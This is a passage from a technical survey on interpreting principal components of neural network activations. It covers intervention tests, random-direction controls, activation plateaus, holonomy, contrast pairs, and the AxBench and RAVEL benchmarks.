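Suppose the coordinate along $v_3$ separates French text from English with 95% accuracy. The activation then contains information about language, but the later layers may not read it from $v_3$. If most of the French texts in the sample are contracts, $v_3$ could track legal language instead. The information could also be a by-product of another computation, or the later layers could read language from a different direction that overlaps with $v_3$.

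Interventions can also mislead. If the model stores the language along two directions and either one is enough, removing one will change very little. A very large push along any direction can damage the model's output in ways that happen to resemble the predicted effect. So the test needs several kinds of evidence and a prediction that could be wrong.

### A test procedure

1. **Write a prediction.** Estimate the direction on one set of documents. Read the 50 texts with the highest coordinates along it, the 50 with the lowest, and some from the middle. Write down the property that seems to change and the output tokens that should become more or less likely in each direction.
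2. **Test it on held-out text.** Have someone who can't see the coordinates label the property in new documents, and check how well the coordinate predicts the labels. Include texts that separate likely confounds, such as French recipes and English contracts. Repeat the whole exercise with a few random directions, because people can find a story in almost any list of 50 texts.
3. **Ablate the direction.** Set its coordinate to the mean and measure the change in output on held-out text. As the first-token results for Llama showed, it matters whether this is one overall mean or a separate mean for each token position.
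4. **Move along it in small steps.** Start from many real activations and go both ways, far enough for the output to change clearly. Use the straight move to test the single direction and the contour path to test the plane.
5. **Measure two things at every step.** One is the total change in the output distribution, and the other is the change in the predicted property.

The usual measure of total change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original next-token probabilities $p$ and the new ones $q$:

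$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. With two possible tokens, changing the probabilities from 50:50 to 60:40 gives a divergence of 0.02, and changing them from 50:50 to about 90:10 gives 0.5.

A large divergence without the predicted change suggests that the step damaged the model's processing in general. The result is most convincing when the predicted property changes clearly, in opposite directions for positive and negative steps, and little else changes.

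### Control directions

Moving activations along a random direction measures how much the output changes when the direction has no special meaning. The simplest way to choose one is to draw each coordinate from the same Gaussian and rescale the vector to length one. In a space of thousands of dimensions, most of that vector's length lies along directions in which activations hardly vary, so it is a weak comparison for a leading principal direction.

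A better control has the same covariance as the activations. With independent standard Gaussian numbers $g_i$, it is

$$u = \sum_i \sqrt{\lambda_i}\, g_i\, v_i,$$

again rescaled to length one. In the worked example with eigenvalues 8 and 2, the activations have an average variance of 5 along the simple random directions and 6 along the covariance-matched ones. Massive activations can ruin this control, though. If one direction has 97% of the variance, most covariance-matched vectors lie almost exactly along it, and the "random" control is really the first principal direction.

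The third control moves the activation $x_0$ towards another real activation $x'$. The direction $x' - x_0$ contains whatever structure real activations have beyond their covariance. But on average, half of its squared length comes from cancelling $x_0$'s own deviation from the mean, which a move along a principal direction doesn't do. Using the difference between two other, unrelated activations as the direction avoids this.

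### Step size

The first principal direction has the most variance by definition, so no control direction can match it. The researcher therefore has to choose between steps of equal Euclidean or equal Mahalanobis length, and the choice can reverse the result.

Suppose that in the worked example a score computed from the output changes by 1 for each unit of distance along $v_1$ and by 1.5 for each unit along $v_2$. The standard deviations along these directions are $\sqrt8 \approx 2.83$ and $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, respectively.

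| Step | Change along $v_1$ | Change along $v_2$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| One unit of ordinary length | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| One standard deviation | 2.83 | 2.12 |

The model seems more sensitive to $v_2$ when the steps have equal ordinary lengths, but more sensitive to $v_1$ when they have equal Mahalanobis lengths. This reversal occurs whenever the response per unit length along $v_2$ is between one and two times the response along $v_1$. For small steps, the KL divergence grows with the square of the step length, so the range for divergences is one to four. If the eigenvalues were in a ratio of 400 to 1, the upper limits of these two ranges would be 20 and 400, respectively.

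It makes sense to report both comparisons, because they answer different questions. Equal ordinary steps measure how strongly the later layers respond to a given displacement, while equal Mahalanobis steps measure how much the normal variation along a direction matters to the output. Ablation is closer to the Mahalanobis comparison, because it moves activations by a root-mean-square distance of one standard deviation, so it tends to have larger effects along high-variance directions.

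### Activation plateaus

The comparison also depends on how far the steps move the activation. Language models often respond very little to small changes in an activation, then abruptly to slightly larger ones. The range over which the model responds very little is called an activation plateau.

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) changed GPT-2 small's residual stream at the last token of 10-token texts, just before the second of its 12 layers, and measured the KL divergence at the output. Rotating a real activation in a random direction barely changed the output until the angle reached about 40 degrees, but the output began to change immediately when they started from an artificial activation drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real ones.

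This matters for contour paths because most of their points are also artificial. A point can be consistent with the mean and covariance of real activations and still lack their robustness. *Activation Plateaus*, an overview of this research, describes another experiment in which real activations had more pronounced plateaus than synthetic ones.

Heimersheim and Mendel also found that moving towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving in a covariance-matched random direction, and that simple random directions had much less effect than either. They initially took the difference between real and covariance-matched directions as a sign that real activations differ along feature directions. In September 2024, Heimersheim added a note that he was less confident in this result because a problem with the random baseline might explain much of it.

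Earlier work had found that sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstruction errors change a model's output far more than random changes to its activations do. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced an improved random baseline, and compared with that baseline, the effect of these errors was no longer abnormally high. The choice of baseline therefore changed the interpretation of published results, and the same problem is likely to arise when testing principal directions.

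### Stable regions

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues moved the last token's activation after the first layer in a straight line from one real activation to another, and measured how far the activation after the last layer moved. They used OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion.

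For prompts with different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very", the output stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again. For prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a fairly steady rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream contains stable regions with sharp boundaries, and that similar prompts tend to share a region.

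The evidence is better for the boundaries than for shared regions. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. In models with random weights, the curves were close to straight lines. But the comparison between similar and dissimilar prompts used only three pairs of each kind, and the difference was smaller in the larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues also divide each curve by its final value, so a straight line shows that the change was gradual, but the change could still have been large.

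They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. A later study found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B when it measured the change near the end of the model, so the difference in Gemma may depend on the version or the method.

The plateaus build up gradually across layers. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found in *Activation plateaus* that the jump in GPT-2 Large became sharper as they increased the number of layers between the change and the measurement. Holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference, but holding the outputs of the multilayer perceptrons fixed removed the plateaus completely. Some pairs of prompts showed no plateau even when nothing was held fixed.

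They also measured how strongly each multilayer perceptron's output responds to small changes in its input, and this sensitivity peaked at the jump. A version of GPT-2 Large without layer normalisation produced almost the same curves, so normalisation isn't necessary for plateaus, although this version started as an ordinary model and could have learned to compensate.

### Reading the response along a smooth path

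A model can respond to a direction even if small steps along it barely change the output, because the starting activation may be inside a plateau. For the same reason, a near-zero gradient at the starting point doesn't show that the model ignores the direction. The path has to continue until the output changes or until it leaves the region where real activations occur.

A fixed step size can also exaggerate small differences. If the output jumps after 10 units along one direction and after 11 along another, a step of 10.5 produces a large change in the first case and almost none in the second, although the sensitivities differ by only about 10%. It is better to plot the whole curve for each direction and compare the distances at which the curves cross a threshold. Heimersheim and Mendel used a divergence of 0.5 as the threshold in some of their tests.

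Averaging can hide the jumps. If the output jumps at an angle between 40 and 80 degrees that depends on the starting activation, the average over many starting activations rises smoothly across that range. A researcher could mistake this for a gradual change in a continuous property, although no individual run changes gradually. Plotting the individual curves prevents this error.

A jump may mean that the path has left the data, or it may mark the boundary between two ordinary predictions. The nearest-neighbour check distinguishes these cases. The researcher can locate a jump more precisely by repeating the path with smaller steps around it. Halfway along a path, the output may still be almost the same as at the start, so the midpoint isn't necessarily a halfway state for the model.

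### Principal directions and their mixtures

The most direct test of principal directions, in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), measures whether a model is more sensitive to two directions than to mixtures of them.

The idea comes from superposition, in which a network computes with overlapping features. The network has to suppress interference between the features while still responding to each one. It should therefore respond sooner to a change concentrated on one feature than to an equally large change spread over several.

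The experiment rotates the last-token activation after an early layer while keeping its length fixed, then measures how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moves. For two perpendicular directions, let $a_0$ and $b_0$ be the sideways displacements at which each one alone takes the response past a threshold. For mixtures, the paper fits the displacements $a$ and $b$ at the threshold with the curve

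$$\left(\frac{a}{a_0}\right)^p + \left(\frac{b}{b_0}\right)^p = 1.$$

With $p = 2$, the curve is an ellipse, and mixtures are as effective as the original directions once each displacement is divided by its own threshold. With $p > 2$, the curve bulges outwards, so a mixture needs a larger scaled displacement to have the same effect. As $p$ grows large, the scaled curve approaches a square, and an even mixture needs a displacement 41% larger than either original direction does.

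The main results come from layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B. Contrastive directions are differences between mean activations for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO searches without labels for directions that have a large effect on later activations. The principal directions came from 10,000 five-token texts. The last column is each mean exponent converted into the extra distance for an even mixture.

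| Directions | Mean exponent | 95% interval | Extra distance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| SAE, most active | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
| Differences between random pairs of activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
| Leading principal directions | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Simple random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

By this measure, the leading principal directions are indistinguishable from random ones. With an exponent of 2, the model may still respond strongly to them, but no more strongly than it does to mixtures of them. We would expect this if the leading principal directions spanned a subspace that the model uses but were arbitrary axes within it.

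The contrastive result held across six model families. It also held when the experimenters changed the layer, token position, text source, threshold and response measure, with mean exponents between 2.24 and 2.63. When they rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. In a small artificial network with known features, the exponent was well above 2 for the true features and fell in the same way. These checks make the measure more credible, but none of them tested principal directions in other models or at other layers.

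The effect is modest, since even contrastive mixtures have to go only about 6% further. The paper argues that imperfect estimates of the features would push the exponent towards 2, so the true effect could be larger. It also acknowledges that plateaus may come from general robustness to unfamiliar activations rather than error correction for individual features.

A high exponent isn't enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with the highest exponent turned up some that didn't otherwise behave like features. Steering with a combination of the "poverty" and "female" directions made Gemma write about poor women, but the paper cautions that such readable effects don't establish that a direction is a feature either. For principal directions, the exponent is best used alongside the held-out prediction, to test whether the individual axes matter.

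### What closed paths can measure

A full turn around a contour path returns the activation to its starting value. The rest of the network computes the same output from the same activation, so the output should also return to its starting value. If it doesn't, the code has an error or some other part of the run has changed.

The shape of the response during the turn is more informative. Suppose a later layer reads the activation with a fixed vector $u$. On the mean-centred ellipse, the reading is

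$$u^Tx(t) = u^Tm + r\left(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,u^Tv_1\cos t + \sqrt{\lambda_2}\,u^Tv_2\sin t\right),$$

which is a single wave with one peak and one trough per turn. A quadratic reading can have two peaks and two troughs. The "country" label in the earlier puzzle would produce such a pattern on a path that crossed the food axis twice. Plateaus would flatten either wave into steps.

Closed paths can also measure holonomy, the rotation left over after carrying a frame (a set of reference directions) around a loop. If you carry an arrow from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator, and back to the pole, without ever turning it relative to the surface, it ends up pointing 90 degrees away from its original direction. On a flat sheet, it would return unchanged. For a small loop, the rotation is approximately the surface's curvature times the enclosed area.

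Holonomy therefore measures how much a layer's response bends, not how sensitive the layer is. A layer that responds strongly but linearly to a principal plane has zero holonomy there.

#### Loops of images

In *Gauge-Invariant Representation Holonomy* (January 2026), Sevetlidis and Pavlidis proposed a way to measure holonomy in image classifiers. They used small networks trained on handwritten digits and ResNet-18 networks trained on photographs. For each test image, they ran PCA on the pixels of the 512 nearest training images and placed a circle of 12 points in the pixel-space plane of two components, so the principal directions describe images rather than activations.

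At each step around the circle, the method selects activations near the midpoint of the step and finds the rotation that best aligns two clouds of these activations. It multiplies the rotations together to get a matrix $H$, and reports

$$h = \frac{\|H - I\|_F}{2\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 0 for no rotation and at most 1.

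This method seems to have a serious problem. In the published algorithm, the two clouds contain the same activations with the same centre, so the best rotation between them is no rotation. The product should therefore be the identity matrix for any network, however curved its activations are. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis use this argument to prove that a linear layer has zero holonomy, but the argument doesn't depend on linearity.

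The measured values fit this explanation. In the first hidden layer of a digit classifier, $h$ was about $6.4 \times 10^{-7}$ at the standard radius. In a separately trained network, it was $3.1 \times 10^{-7}$ for a loop of radius zero and about $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ for small real loops. These values are roughly the size of rounding errors in single-precision arithmetic. When the method used different neighbours for the two ends of each step, $h$ rose to 0.22, but that number mixes any real rotation with the difference between the neighbours.

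One small network reached $3.0 \times 10^{-4}$, well above the other values, on a loop that shifted an image one pixel at a time. This may be because the alignment is unstable when a cloud has almost no variation in some directions. Across 20 networks, the reported correlation with resistance to adversarial attacks fell from about 0.8 to a weak 0.22–0.28 after accounting for accuracy on ordinary images.

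#### Loops in Gemma's activations

*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, July 2026) uses a different method that doesn't have this problem. It places loops directly in the activation space of Gemma 2 2B, after block 12, and measures their effect on the residual stream after block 13. At each point on a loop, it computes how the next block transforms the two directions that span the plane. It carries the frame from one transformed plane to the next, then divides the frame's final rotation by the area the loop encloses.

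Richards compared three kinds of plane at 390 activations, each from the last token of a 64-token Wikipedia passage:

- Active planes used two SAE features that were active at that point, chosen as the strongest usable pair.
- Mixed planes used one active SAE feature and one inactive feature.
- Random planes used two random directions.

None of the planes used principal components. Before examining the measurements, Richards registered a prediction that active planes would have more holonomy than mixed ones. The active planes had about 26% less, with a 95% interval of 14% to 36% less. The size of the activation's component within the plane overlapped too little between the random planes and the others, so the study is inconclusive about the random planes.

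The difference is credible because of the preregistration, but its cause is unclear. The active planes contain two strong features that the model is using, while the mixed planes contain only one. Richards also had to move the centres of the loops to match the planes for size. The typical displacement was 10.6 loop radii for active planes and 13.9 for mixed planes, so the loops may not surround natural activations. A planned check with Mahalanobis distance was impossible because 390 activations can't determine a covariance in 2,304 dimensions.

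The frame can also stretch and shear as it goes around. A later analysis found that differences in its overall distortion accounted for about 40% of the variation in the gap between active and mixed planes, so the measured "rotation" may partly reflect distortion. Repeating the experiment with principal planes would require controls matched for variance, distortion and activation strength.

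## What principal components have been found to encode

Some researchers run PCA on broad data, such as photographs of many subjects. Others construct data that varies mainly in one respect, such as whether a statement is true. In constructed data, a component can closely match a property because the researcher has removed most other variation.

### Broad data in image classifiers

In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) studied a ResNet-18 that classifies small photographs into ten classes with 92.5% accuracy. For each of the network's eight blocks, they trained three simple classifiers on the first $d$ principal components of the block's output activations and found the smallest $d$ that reached 90% of the best accuracy for that block. Two or three components were enough in the last three blocks. Throughout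 the second half of the network, the necessary components held only 20–40% of the variance.

The other 60–80% of the variance could also distinguish the classes but be largely redundant. Harley and colleagues think that each class has collapsed to a tight cluster by the fifth block. If the ten cluster centres are equally far apart, they span nine dimensions with equal variance in each, so any two of these dimensions hold 22% of the variance and any three hold 33%. Ten tight clusters will usually stay separate when projected onto only two or three dimensions.

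Each of the ten classes, such as "frog" or "ship", corresponds to a position in the subspace, because three components are too few for each class to have its own.

In the earlier blocks, however, a classifier that compares each image with its nearest neighbours did best with about 100 components, while a linear classifier kept improving until it had all of them. The low-variance components therefore held useful information about the classes. Harley and colleagues advise against keeping just enough components to explain 90% of the variance, since that percentage is a poor guide to what a classifier needs. This is an early result from one small network, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

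In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tried to interpret individual principal components. For each component, they used a straight path through the mean activation, from the component's smallest observed value to its largest. They optimised an image to reproduce the activation at each of 32 points on the path, then looked for a property that changed along the sequence of images.

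Dey and colleagues first tested the method on 28 artificial filters that respond to stripes and differ in the stripes' spacing, angle and phase (which bands are dark and which are light). PCA found spacing and phase but missed angle, whereas ICA found all three. They suggest that PCA missed angle because its components have to be perpendicular.

Researchers expected to find seven properties in the first layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, based on earlier studies of its neurons. With 16 components, PCA found five of them and ICA found all seven. In the second layer, PCA found six and ICA again found seven. The researchers judged the matches by eye and warn that people notice the changes they expect to see, so small differences in these counts don't mean much.

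Later work on AlexNet, an older image classifier, found that principal components gave more complete explanations than individual neurons did, and that people could interpret them more easily. This is a good reason to prefer principal components to neurons, at least in AlexNet. But principal components can still mix features, as PCA's failure on the artificial filters shows.

### Response format in a chat model

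In language models, the first principal component computed over all tokens often reflects massive activations or vector length, so it helps to restrict which tokens are included. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) used only the last token of each prompt. They ran LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on multiple-choice questions about everyday science and removed the leading components at layer 12 by setting their coordinates to the mean.

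Removing the first component caused 62% of responses to gain, lose or change a stock phrase such as "Sure! Here is the response". Another 21% had other changes in wording, and 17% stayed identical. The meaning stayed the same in 87% of cases. Liu and colleagues conclude that this component mainly controls response format.

Removing the first three components had a larger effect. In the worked example, the model began to explain each option and assess whether it was valid. Liu and colleagues infer that the second and third components help the model turn its reasoning into a conclusion. Removing the first ten had little further effect, and removing components at layer 6 or layer 20 didn't affect the final answers.

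The percentages are decent evidence that the first component affects format, but the opening phrase may be the easiest thing to change. The model always chose its most likely next token, so a small change in the activations could replace "Sure!" with the start of an answer, and the rest of the response would then follow a different pattern. Removing a random direction with matched variance would show how often this happens regardless of which direction is removed. The conclusion about the second and third components is weaker because it relies more on individual examples.

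Liu and colleagues also found that the largest eigenvalues were nearly identical, which made individual components hard to follow from layer to layer, so they compared subspaces instead. The first component stayed almost unchanged between neighbouring layers, while the subspace spanned by the first three changed sharply at layers 4 and 12. Because the eigenvalues were so close, another sample of questions might rotate the components, so "the format component" may be less stable than the three-dimensional subspace that contains it.

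### Why contrast pairs work

A researcher who wants a component for one property can use contrast pairs to remove other sources of variation before running PCA. A contrast pair is two versions of the same text that differ in that property. For example, one version of a film review might end with "label: positive" and the other with "label: negative", so that exactly one label is correct.

Suppose the activations for the two versions of text $i$ are

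$$x_i^+ = a_i + b + y_i t + \text{noise}, \qquad x_i^- = a_i - b - y_i t + \text{noise}.$$

Here $a_i$ is everything the versions share, such as topic and style, $b$ is the effect of the added label's wording, and $t$ is the direction for truth. The number $y_i$ is $1$ if the positive label is correct and $-1$ if the negative one is. Subtracting gives

$$x_i^+ - x_i^- = 2b + 2y_i t + \text{noise}.$$

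The shared part $a_i$ has disappeared. Subtracting the mean of each version also removes the term $2b$, which is the same for every pair, leaving only the truth term and some noise.

Suppose topic contributes a variance of 100 along one direction, truth contributes a variance of 1 along another, and independent noise adds 1 in every direction. Before subtraction, the variances along the topic and truth directions are 101 and 2, so PCA ranks topic first. After subtraction, these variances are 2 and 6. The noise has doubled because each difference contains two noisy activations, but truth is now the largest source of variance.

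In an early example from word embeddings, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracted one word's vector from the other's, and ran PCA on the differences. The first component explained far more variance than any other. Ten random vectors in 300 dimensions would give ten components with roughly 7–14% of the variance each, so this result is unlikely to be due to chance. But ten pairs is a small sample, and the plot of words sorted by gender along this direction includes only selected words.

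Burns and colleagues (2023) searched the internal activations of language models using contrast pairs, which are two versions of the same statement. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction along which the two versions receive confident and opposite scores, without using the correct answers. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 69.2% for the first principal component of the differences between paired activations and 69.8% for a related method, linear discriminant analysis.

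The simpler methods therefore reached 97% and 98% of CCS's accuracy. These ratios overstate their performance a bit because guessing between two labels would already score about 50%. Above that baseline, PCA achieved 91% of CCS's gain and the other method 93%. Even so, most of the performance comes from the pairs. The remaining gap may exist because CCS can learn an offset, while the simpler methods always divided the scores at zero. Comparing AUROC (also called AUC) would test this, because it doesn't depend on where the scores are divided.

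The similarity makes sense mathematically. Let $p$ and $q$ be the two versions' scores along some direction, each with mean zero. The variance of their difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(p - q) = E[p^2] + E[q^2] - 2E[pq].$$

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, and the last term adds to the total when the scores have opposite signs. So PCA on the differences already favours confident and opposite scores, much as CCS does.

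Contrast pairs remove only what the two versions share. In the film reviews, the positive label is correct exactly when the review is favourable, so a direction for whether the label's tone matches the review's would do as well on this test as a direction for truth. Testing the component on statements about geography would help distinguish the two. The researcher also needs at least one known answer to tell which end of the component means "true", because the sign is arbitrary.

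### In-context tasks

In *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, Lee and Vijayan (2026) studied in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They gave six language models prompts with five solved examples and a final query. The six tasks included finding antonyms and naming a country's capital. They collected activations from every token and layer, rescaled them to unit length, and kept 30 principal components, which accounted for 40–90% of the variance, depending on the model and task.

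For each component and layer, they tested whether the answer's coordinate $a$ is a simple combination of the query's coordinate $q$ and the separator's coordinate $s$:

$$a = \alpha q + \beta s + \gamma.$$

The separator is the punctuation between the query and the answer. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the same for all 1,000 examples. The three highest $R^2$ values averaged between 0.65 and 0.99 across the 36 combinations of model and task, and between 0.01 and 0.02 when the answers were shuffled.

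The shuffled control rules out chance, but token position could still explain the fit. If a component encodes how far into the prompt a token is, then a query, its separator and its answer would have similar coordinates because they are close together, and the formula would fit well whatever the task. Shuffling destroys this match too. In a second control, Lee and Vijayan replaced each answer with a neutral token from the same prompt, and $R^2$ again fell to nearly zero. This makes it unlikely that a property shared by the whole prompt explains the fit, but it doesn't rule out position. Shuffling answers only among examples at the same position would be a better control.

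Lee and Vijayan also altered the last separator in five layers. They doubled its coordinates along the three components with the highest $R^2$, then made a change of the same size along the three with the lowest. The table shows how often the model's answer changed in each case.

| Model | Person–sport, high / low | Country–capital, high / low | Product–company, high / low |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia-12B | 100% / 10% | 100% / 25% | 100% / 16% |
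| GPT-NeoX-20B | 100% / 9% | 96% / 8% | 100% / 18% |
| GPT-J-6B | 98% / 12% | 99% / 1% | 100% / 8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70% / 2% | 72% / 0% | 9% / 6% |

The difference is large in the three older models. The newest model, Gemma, shows a clear difference on two tasks but almost none on the third, even though the formula fitted well there ($R^2 = 0.89$). A good fit therefore doesn't guarantee that the model depends on those components.

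Any change of answer counts in this test, even one to nonsense. The results show that the model is sensitive to the chosen components, but not that it solves the task by adding vectors. A stricter test would set the coordinates to the values for a different query and check whether the model gives that query's answer.

Lee and Vijayan's method of selecting components is at least as interesting as their results for comparing principal components with features. Three of the 30 components mattered most, but they had to find these by their fit to the task. In GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, component 9 fitted the antonym task well across many layers, but examining only the top three components by variance would have missed it.

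### Beliefs about a hidden state

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, tested whether the 2,048-dimensional activations of Qwen-3-1.7B, a small language model, contain an intermediate quantity whose correct value is known exactly. They gave the model long sequences of symbols from a hidden Markov model, a system that moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can calculate the probability of each hidden state. This set of probabilities, called the belief, is the quantity they looked for in the activations.

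They ran PCA at each layer, kept the first $k$ components, and fitted a linear map from these to the belief. With three hidden states and $k = 9$, the map worked well on new sequences only in the early and late layers. With $k = 243$, it was nearly perfect from layer 1 onwards.

The belief here has only two independent numbers, because the three probabilities add up to 1, so a linear map needs at most two directions in activation space to read it. But those two directions didn't match two principal components, and in the middle layers they didn't lie within the span of the first nine. The belief was still easy to read from a subspace with about 12% of the model's dimensions.

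To test whether the model used this information, Dai and colleagues ran it on one sequence and replaced part of an activation with values from another. They made three kinds of replacement, using systems with four hidden states and $k = 8$:

- They replaced the whole activation.
- They replaced only its first eight components.
- They made the smallest change for which the linear map would return the other sequence's belief.

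In most layers, all three moved the model's prediction towards the one implied by the other sequence, so eight components were enough to control the prediction, even though reading the belief almost perfectly could take many more. A rough version of the belief may have been enough because the test counted how often the most likely next symbol changed as intended.

The exceptions show why we need separate tests for whether a belief can be read from activations and whether the model uses it. When the system changed state slowly and its symbols were noisy, the belief was already easy to read in layers 0–2, but even replacing the whole activation there had little effect. A poor choice of components can't explain this, because the replacement included every component. Later layers probably recalculated the belief from the earlier tokens, which the replacement had left unchanged.

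The mismatch was even larger in another model, OLMo-2-1B. A linear map could recover the belief accurately from the activation, but replacing the activation did not change the prediction as intended. OLMo also predicted the sequences less well.

Dai and colleagues compared several quantities that the model might calculate. One was a bigram prediction, which depends only on the latest symbol. It was easy to read in every case, but changing it had almost no effect when good predictions required a longer history. Changing a prediction based on a short window of recent symbols had the strongest effect overall. They conclude that the model approximates the ideal belief from recent symbols instead of calculating it exactly. The readable "belief" may therefore partly be a quantity similar to the one the model uses, and researchers can't distinguish the two from principal components without interventions.

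### Properties spread over many components

A property can be almost undetectable in each principal component alone but very clear in the subspace the components span. Suppose two equally common groups of texts have Gaussian activations with the same within-group covariance. Their means differ by four within-group standard deviations along one direction, which is spread equally across 100 whitened principal coordinates. The best linear classifier then gets the following AUROC scores.

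| Components used | AUROC |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 25 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.88 |
| 75 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.998 |

A researcher who inspected the 100 components separately would probably conclude that none of them encodes the property. Keeping the first 50 together would reveal the property, but the researcher would underestimate how clearly the activations separate the groups. In this example, finding the right direction requires either labels or an assumption about its structure, such as the ones behind ICA and SAEs.

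A contour path that rotates in the plane of two components can change only the part of the property that lies in that plane. In the example, the plane contains 2% of the squared length of the property's direction, so a flat response to the rotation would be weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property.

### Detection and steering on AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison between PCA and other ways of choosing a direction. It tests about a dozen methods on 500 concepts in two instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models, at two layers each. For each concept, another language model wrote 72 responses that contained it, and the Gemma model under test wrote 72 ordinary responses for comparison.

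The detection test measures how well a method's score separates new texts with the concept from texts without it. The texts without it include hard cases, such as texts that use a word from the concept in a different sense. An AUROC of 0.65 means a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it 65% of the time.

In the steering test, Wu and colleagues added a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model answered ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. Wu and colleagues tried 14 multiples for each concept, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions, and reported its score on the other half.

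| Method | How it chooses the direction | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Difference in means | Mean with the concept minus mean without it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Trained to classify tokens | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, chosen with labels | Best match on the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | First component of differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
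| SAE | Automatic description of the feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | First component of examples with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Prompting | No direction | 0.929 | 0.894 |

PCA did poorly at concept detection, although Wu and colleagues call it impressive that an unsupervised method beat chance. The poor result isn't surprising, because every example in PCA's training set contains the concept, so the first component describes how these examples differ, perhaps in topic or length. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference when they included examples without the concept. The concept then contributes to the variance, but evidently not enough to determine the first component. Gemma's massive activations on special tokens may also affect the first component, since every example contains such tokens.

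Linear artificial tomography also subtracts activations before PCA, but it pairs them at random. If two activations are independent and each has covariance $C$, their difference has covariance $2C$, so the subtraction alone leaves the principal directions unchanged. The method then rescales each difference to unit length, which can change the directions. Contrast pairs work because the two texts differ only in the property. AxBench's examples aren't matched in this way, so its results aren't evidence against PCA on proper contrast pairs.

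Another of their scores, F1, slightly overstates PCA's performance. It combines the share of flagged texts that contain the concept with the share of texts containing the concept that are flagged. When half the texts contained the concept, PCA scored between 0.70 and 0.77, but flagging every text would score 0.67. When only about 1% contained it, PCA scored between 0.04 and 0.16.

All the directions in the table did badly at steering compared with prompting. The lowest nonzero overall score for a response is 1, so PCA's average of 0.105 means that at most about one response in ten satisfied all three criteria. Even for the difference in means, the share was at most about one in four.

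The linear probe best shows why the two rankings differ. It was almost the best detector in the table but slightly worse than PCA at steering. A probe can tilt its direction to cancel irrelevant variation, but moving an activation along the tilted direction changes those irrelevant properties too. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's comparison of detection and steering.

Both SAE rows use the same dictionary of features, but detection rises from 0.695 to 0.917 when the feature is chosen using labelled examples. PCA always used its first component. A fairer comparison would use the same labels to choose the best of 100 or 1,000 components, though PCA might still fail if the concept is spread over many of them, as in the example above.

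A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 at detection, nearly as high as the best methods. Many of the concepts must therefore be easy to recognise from vocabulary, so a high score is weak evidence that the model itself uses the direction.

### Changing one attribute and leaving the others

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) evaluates methods on a harder task, which tests whether a set of directions controls one attribute of an entity without affecting the others. For example, while the model processes "Paris is in the continent of", the researcher replaces the part of its activation along those directions with the corresponding part from a sentence about Tokyo. If that part encodes the continent, the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The same replacement in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

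The Cause score is the share of cases in which the intended attribute changes correctly, and the Isolate score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The Disentangle score is the average of the two. A Disentangle score of 50% doesn't show that a method has separated the attributes, because replacing the entire activation could achieve close to 100% on Cause and 0% on Isolate, while replacing nothing would do the reverse.

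In this benchmark, Huang and colleagues train a classifier to predict the attribute from all the principal components, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. They keep every component with a large enough weight, so PCA isn't limited to its first component. They choose SAE features in the same way. The benchmark therefore compares sets of directions that were selected using labels.

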